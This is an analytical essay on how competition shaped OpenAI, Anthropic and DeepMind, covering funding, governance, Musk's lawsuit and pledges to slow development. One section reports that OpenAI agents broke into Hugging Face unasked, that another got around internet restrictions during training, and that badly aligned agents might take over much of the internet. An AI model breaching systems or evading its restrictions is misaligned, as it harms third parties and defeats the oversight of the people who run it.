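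Karpathy added that becoming an ordinary company would attract investment, but developing a product would take staff away from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. He thought the most promising plan was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for its research with profits from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, adding that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, and that even then the chance was small. Karpathy worked for Tesla when he wrote the email to Musk, his employer, who had been proposing the same merger.

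Brockman agreed with Musk that OpenAI had to change course but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He wanted to expand OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build its own hardware and a massive data centre. He thought its biggest advantage was the "moral high ground", which it could keep by trying its best to remain a non-profit and by working harder on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He reported that some people were prepared to donate, but that there was a "very large appetite" for investing.

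Musk left the board three weeks later. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he had left because he couldn't take control of the laboratory, while Musk said he had wanted to concentrate on his other companies (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). His emails suggest he also left because he thought OpenAI had already lost. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting he encouraged the staff to look for billions of dollars a year and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

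In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering a new way to raise money. Four or five large corporations would invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. They seemed willing to accept these terms just to gain access to the technology. This was an early version of the capped-profit company that OpenAI announced a year later. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman's report from January 2018 partly supports this claim, since investors were offering far more than donors. But the amount OpenAI needed depended on its aim of keeping up with Google.

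On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. He was also negotiating to move its computing to Microsoft from Google, the company OpenAI was founded to counter. Musk answered within minutes that this sounded good. But on 26 December he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He said OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that without a dramatic change its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was 0 percent, "Not 1%".

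His forecast applied only if OpenAI didn't raise billions, which it later did. But he had also told the others that Tesla was the only path with a hope of matching Google, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later without Tesla's help. His rule about overestimating competitors may have contributed to the mistake.

### The "countries plan" and the alleged Chinese project

The emails from OpenAI's founders are mainly about a race between laboratories. An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, contains two reports of OpenAI's leaders speaking of a race between countries.

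The first report concerns what staff called the "countries plan". In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, presented ways to avoid a global arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, the *New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time. It also says the plan was popular with executives, who gave it up only after employees talked about resigning.

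OpenAI denies this. It called the description "ridiculous" and said nobody had taken such a plan seriously. It said people had at most discussed, in general terms, what kinds of framework might encourage nations to cooperate.

Hedley and Clark have put their names to their recollections, though Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Hedley recalled Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" These words are Hedley's summary of what the logic seemed to be, so they aren't evidence of what Brockman said. Brockman's email of July 2017 confirms that he was already thinking about a government project, but a project with one government differs from an auction between several. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the plan as a matter of national security.

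If the *New Yorker*'s account is right, OpenAI's leaders considered starting a race between governments to fund their own race against other companies. Each government would have had to contribute for fear of what the others might get, even if none of them had wanted AGI beforehand.

The second report is that Altman, from 2017 onwards, told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" when he asked for public money. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, he repeated the claim in several meetings and promised evidence that he never supplied. Officials looked into it and found no evidence that the project existed. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to officials, but stressed the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety. The denial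 that PC Gamer quotes concerns only the countries plan, not this claim.

American intelligence failed to find a secret project, but that doesn't prove there wasn't one. Altman may also have been exaggerating something real, since China had published its national AI plan that July. But if he believed in a Chinese Manhattan Project, he had good reason to warn his co-founders. In the emails that the litigants had released by the end of 2024, China appears as a rival only in the exchange about the *New York Times* article. Nobody in that exchange mentions a secret project, and Altman isn't among the recipients. The co-founders may have discussed one in redacted passages or unrecorded conversations, but on the available evidence the claim looks more like a way to raise money than a belief that guided OpenAI's decisions.

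### Rivals, compute and control

The founders gave reasons at the time for most of the decisions in the letters. The table lists each reason beside the most plausible alternative.

| Decision | Main reason in the letters | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a laboratory (2015) | To have someone other than Google build AGI first | The founders' wish to decide how people use AGI |
| Announce $1 billion (2015) | Google's and Facebook's spending | A start-up's need for publicity |
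| Raise salaries by $100,000 (2015) | DeepMind's expected counteroffers | Ordinary competition for scarce staff |
| Expand to 5,000 GPUs (2017) | The size of the experiments | Google's much larger cluster |
| Plan a for-profit company (2017) | The future cost of compute | The prospect of owning shares; fear of China |
| Reject Musk's terms (2017) | To keep any one person from controlling AGI | The other founders' wish for power |
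| Reject a merger with Tesla (2018) | The staff's unwillingness to work there | The leaders' wish to stay independent |
| Look for investors with capped returns (2018) | The future cost of compute | Google's lead; the corporations' wish for access |

OpenAI's decisions followed a rival's behaviour most directly in its first months. From 2017 onwards, its leaders usually explained their plans by the cost of compute, but that cost was partly a result of the race. Sutskever could estimate how much hardware AGI would need without considering Google. But he also predicted that hardware would become ten times faster every year, so buying it early made sense mainly if someone else might build AGI first.

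Concerns about control affected where OpenAI sought money more than whether it sought money at all. The founders turned down Musk's terms and then Tesla's billion-dollar budget, although either might have helped them catch Google sooner. They kept searching until they found investors who would accept capped returns and leave the non-profit in charge.

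## What competition did to a non-profit's promises

OpenAI's leaders wanted to put their mission ahead of profit, and they believed that only a laboratory at the frontier could influence how AGI affected society. They came to expect that staying there would cost billions of dollars, but a non-profit has no shares to sell. They therefore had to offer investors something without giving them the power to overrule the mission. OpenAI tried to do this through a series of public commitments. Each could protect the mission only if it restricted OpenAI and someone could enforce it.

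### The 2015 announcement

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and strongly encourage its researchers to publish. The founders hoped to build a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

Most of this was a statement of intent, which OpenAI could revise whenever it liked. The legal limits on non-profits were firmer. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the founders had incorporated OpenAI, and California, where it operated, could sue it for breaking them. Donors usually can't sue unless they attached conditions to their gifts.

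The founders also left themselves room to hold technology back. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it was issued. That version called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Under either wording, OpenAI would decide how much to share.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

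The clause addresses the most dangerous part of a race, when two laboratories are close to AGI and neither has time for adequate precautions. If the second laboratory stops, the first can slow down without losing, and it gains the second's staff and computers. But the first laboratory has to believe that the second will stop, or it will keep hurrying.

The clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival took safety seriously and how likely it was to succeed. Researchers who joined a laboratory because they consider it the most careful may find it hard to say that a competitor deserves to win. The clause also did not settle which laboratory should stop if two were equally close to AGI. If both had a 60 percent chance of building it within two years, each could wait for the other to stop.

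The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI could keep both commitments by racing until a careful rival was nearly finished and then stopping. But the better it kept its promise to stay at the frontier, the less likely any rival was to get far enough ahead that OpenAI would have to stop.

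In its Charter, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act in someone else's interest) is to humanity. Humanity cannot sue in court, so enforcing the clause was up to OpenAI's board.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the stop-and-assist clause among the parts of the company's structure that gave it good incentives. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out, as Euronews (2026) reported. That month Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, which would leave no single winner for OpenAI to stop competing with and assist.

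Altman's reasoning may be sincere, but OpenAI also had much more to lose by keeping the promise in 2026 than in 2018. Stopping would have meant giving up one of the most valuable companies in the world, rather than a research programme. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers the promise withdrawn.

### A ceiling on investors' returns

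The capped-profit company of 2019 protected OpenAI's mission more strongly than the Charter did because its investors signed contracts agreeing that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold such stakes, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors received little or nothing.

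The table shows how the 100-times cap would divide the returns on a $10 million investment, the amount in TechCrunch's example. It also shows a six-times cap for comparison.

| Total return on $10 million | Investor's part, 100-times cap | Non-profit's part, 100-times cap | Investor's part, 6-times cap | Non-profit's part, 6-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 0 | $50 million | 0 |
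| $600 million | $600 million | 0 | $60 million | $540 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 | $60 million | $940 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $60 million | $4.94 billion |

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that the cap also reduced the temptation to take catastrophic risks. This is true only when the risky plan could return more than the cap allows. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly return $500 million on the $10 million investment, while a reckless plan has a one-in-four chance of returning $3 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $750 million on average, so an investor would prefer it. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion, its average falls to $250 million, and the investor would prefer the cautious plan. But if the cautious plan returned $100 million and the reckless one had a one-in-four chance of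 returning $1 billion, the cap would make no difference and the investor would still prefer the reckless plan.

A lower cap would therefore have done more for safety, and OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower ones. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". OpenAI didn't publish the terms. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, according to Fortune (2019), so outsiders couldn't work out how much of OpenAI's future wealth belonged to the non-profit.

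The non-profit and its investors could also agree to change the caps. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that under a new rule the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would more than double within four years. The non-profit needed more capital and was negotiating with investors who wanted higher returns.

By then, reaching the original cap was no longer a remote possibility. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure, but if first-round investors bought in at a $3 billion valuation, they would have reached their cap at $300 billion, before accounting for shares issued later. Investors valued OpenAI at that amount in March 2025.

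### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, used the non-profit board's power over the company to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't need the consent of any investor, including Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars.

Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

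The board had the legal right to remove Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have controlled an almost empty laboratory while the same people built the same systems at an ordinary company. Competition for researchers made the employees' threat to leave believable, because most of them would have had nowhere comparable to go if OpenAI had been the only laboratory of its kind.

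The employees may have had other reasons. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the directors gave them almost no explanation for the dismissal. Many were also loyal to Altman.

The board may not have been trying to slow OpenAI down. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so trust and safety may not have been separate issues.

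During the crisis the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, described the discussions in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would accept a merger with a like-minded rival, and this was probably the closest it has come to one. But the directors considered it because they wanted new leadership, not because a competitor was about to reach AGI.

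### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation that involved the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The new company has no profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to everything above the old cap for a 26 percent share of the company. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

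This exchange favours the foundation if OpenAI becomes a successful but ordinary technology company, because under the old terms the non-profit would have received little until investors reached their caps. The foundation probably does worse if OpenAI builds AGI and earns the enormous sums that its founders imagined, since most of that money would once have gone to the non-profit. OpenAI had capped investors' returns with such sums in mind, but the new terms give investors a larger share of them.

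The attorneys general obtained some new protections. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. These terms give state officials specific commitments to enforce, which the Charter never did. The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

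OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions year by year and shows that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety or freedom from the need for financial returns. It keeps only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. The change shows what OpenAI wanted to emphasise, but its agreements with the attorneys general matter more for what it is allowed to do.

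### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked a federal court to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He claimed that its leaders had breached a charitable trust by taking donations for a non-profit and using them to build a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit had expired. Because the jurors answered yes, they didn't have to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The jury was only advisory because of the type of claim, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict.

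The verdict shows how hard it is for a donor to time such a lawsuit. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years, and until late in the process it could point out that the non-profit was still in control. The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI was entitled to restructure, or that a donor can never hold an AI laboratory to its founding purpose.

Musk said he would appeal. Because other claims in the case were still open, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the two he had lost. When Mondaq's account appeared after 10 August, she had not granted that request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae reported no further progress towards an appeal in late November.

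In the remaining claims, Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. The judge has doubted whether these claims are plausible, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. A separate antitrust lawsuit that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI in Texas is due for trial on 15 March 2027.

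### DeepMind and Anthropic

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, and one option was a structure that non-profits use. They thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May.

Google owned DeepMind and covered its losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. Competition from OpenAI had given Google another reason to bring its researchers closer to its products.

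Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own laboratory in 2021. They built protection into the company while they still controlled it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors.

Unlike OpenAI's old board, the trustees choose the company's directors and don't run it themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees would also have the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023 if they made a decision that most of the staff opposed.

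Anthropic made its most specific promise in its own 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

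A reasonable argument for this change is that if a rival is a few weeks behind and will continue regardless, a pause at one laboratory delays dangerous AI by only a few weeks and leaves the less careful laboratory in front. But the old promise was most valuable in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and the new one doesn't apply then. Neither the public benefit corporation nor the Trust prevented the change, since such structures can allow directors to put safety first without requiring them to do so when it is expensive.

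### Does a careful laboratory have to race?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that careful people should build frontier AI because others will build it anyway. Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the idea behind Anthropic was that it could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without Anthropic. He calls the process a "race to the top", in which other laboratories can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and have to match its practices to attract the same researchers and customers.

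In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He heads a company that benefits from this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, since the employees' threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 shows how much power scarce researchers have.

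Competitors have also publicly copied Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway, because governments were asking for such frameworks.

Imitation between laboratories can also weaken safety. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its competitors' position.

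Amodei concedes that there is a tension in his strategy, because the race to the top works better for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. If even the best safety practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the gains in safety do not justify the race towards superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals without being in first place.

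The history of the field supports part of this charge. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Musk, who had come to distrust OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All four laboratories presented themselves as safer than existing ones, and each had to compete for the same researchers, chips and investors. In the 2013 race model, newcomers that distrust their rivals tend to make the race more dangerous.

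The strongest reply is that Anthropic has sometimes given up its place in the race. It says it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it because it didn't want to speed up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei said this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These are real sacrifices, if Amodei's estimate is right. But the 2022 decision delayed competition by only a few months, which illustrates how little one laboratory can achieve by waiting when another is ready to release.

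The Charter's claim that advocacy alone is insufficient is also open to question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, doesn't build frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 METR published evidence that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast. An organisation can therefore inform the public and governments about the frontier without racing. However, METR's influence still depended on Anthropic agreeing to let it in. A law that gave inspectors access would remove that dependence and one of the arguments for starting another laboratory.

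We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI or Anthropic had never existed. The case for entering the race was strongest when there was one dominant, perhaps careless laboratory, as Musk believed there was in 2015. It gets weaker as more laboratories enter, because each newcomer adds competition but has less influence over the field. The case also depends on the newcomer staying more careful than its rivals for many years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised promises are a reason to doubt that this will happen, although they don't prove that either laboratory has become less careful than the others.

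### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI responded in August by pausing for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

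Another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

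OpenAI could make these decisions without an agreement because it had its own reasons to fear a model it couldn't control. The decisions show that a leading company will stop for weeks when it fears its own systems, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger it shared with everyone else.

#### A proposal to pace the frontier

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. It links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees. Amodei argued that slowing down was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

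He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models would let researchers make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

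The evaluators were meant to make cooperation possible by letting outsiders verify that each company was keeping its promises. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but says they have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property from competitors.

Competition law is another obstacle. Courts may treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledged that, for this reason, some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. Two chief executives who want to slow down may therefore be unable to make a binding agreement, even though each could legally slow down alone.

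Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model private would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from using it to build the next one.

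According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

#### What Anthropic did next

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

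Anthropic delayed its next model without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would halve a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker, which republishes commentary hostile to the proposal, notes that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

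Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November and went public ten days later, so the delay did the company no harm that customers could see that season, and a reputation for caution may have helped it. The blog also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had told prospective investors about it in October, in a document where false statements could bring legal penalties, and had warned them that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors.

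Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait only slightly limits the feedback that could turn a small lead into a large one, because the company can continue that research with its older models in the meantime.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so waiting 14 days per generation would total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

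Amodei opposes stopping, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead, he asked Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over Häggström's six generations. According to Freedom Bunker, the French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that the plan gives the regulator too much power and that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

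Such a law would also bind only companies under US jurisdiction, and Trump had already responded to the September proposal with an argument about winning.

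## Investment figures and what drove them

The laboratories revised their promises partly because they needed investors' money, and the sums have grown since. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. Investors may think the first company to build AGI will win a decisive prize, or they may simply expect customers to pay for AI as they pay for other software. Either expectation can justify the same investment, so we can't infer the motive from the amounts alone. For two of the early deals, we have some record of the buyers' reasoning.

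### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but declined to name the price. In *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), AFP cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a figure of $400 million from the news site Re/code, while Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million.

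Although DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, Re/code's sources described Google's purchase, which Larry Page led himself, as largely a way to hire talented researchers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* concluded that Google wanted more intelligent products. Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, so companies were already competing for the same researchers.

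The price Google paid can be explained without any ambition to build AGI. Google's revenue in 2013 was about $60 billion, so an improvement that raised it by 1 percent would have brought in more than the purchase price within a year. The evidence about Google's motives comes from reporters and outsiders, not from Page's own letters, so it can't rule out a grander ambition.

### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

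Two lawsuits have made Microsoft's motives much easier to study. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for computing worth about $300 million at list prices to extend OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 to teams of five. In the discussion that followed, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Nadella told colleagues that Musk thought OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of any.

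Microsoft turned the request down. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that OpenAI ran the Dota project with Google instead. In considering a refusal, Microsoft's executives worried about Amazon, their main competitor in cloud computing. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, thought the worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

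Microsoft did not invest when it heard that AGI might be near, but by June 2019 its executives had a different reason to do so. On 12 June, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) describes the email as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. A redacted copy is available as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

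Scott explained that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had built the model at least six months before Microsoft started, and had used the extra year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

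Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it explained "why I want us to do this". His wording suggests he already favoured the deal, so the email may have set out his reasons rather than persuaded him.

The visible text of Scott's email is about search, email and infrastructure, and never mentions AGI. But most of the email is redacted, and he may have discussed AGI in those parts. Scott wrote that the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was driving everything from data centre design to chip design. He had dismissed these laboratories while they were competing to win games, but changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language. Belief in AGI may therefore have influenced Microsoft indirectly, by leading the laboratories to build systems that proved valuable for ordinary products, where Microsoft feared falling behind.

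Other executives had more doubts. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition. Hood dismissed OpenAI's profit cap as too high to restrict anyone much, but expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing. In return for $1 billion, Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Microsoft also supplied 85 percent of the partners' capital, which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure.

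Microsoft's later investments depended more openly on sales. In 2022 Altman told OpenAI's staff they needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. By January 2023, when Microsoft made that investment, ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people. The revenue target was only 1 percent of $10 billion, so Microsoft must have expected sales to grow very quickly or valued something besides sales.

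During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million for each of roughly 770 employees. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for all of them to join a competitor. The estimate indicates how much Microsoft feared its rivals. Any company might fear losing a scarce group of skilled people to a competitor, but few have ever considered spending so much to prevent it.

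### The figures from 2014 to 2026

By late 2026 the two leading laboratories were earning a great deal from customers. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Brian Merchant put OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2024 at $3.4 billion.

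Annualised revenue figures need care because they estimate a year's revenue by multiplying a shorter period's. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the $70 billion figure was a projection for the end of the year. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, is closer to the lower figure.

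Investors also became more cautious that autumn. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported. It eventually raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering on 18 November and another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

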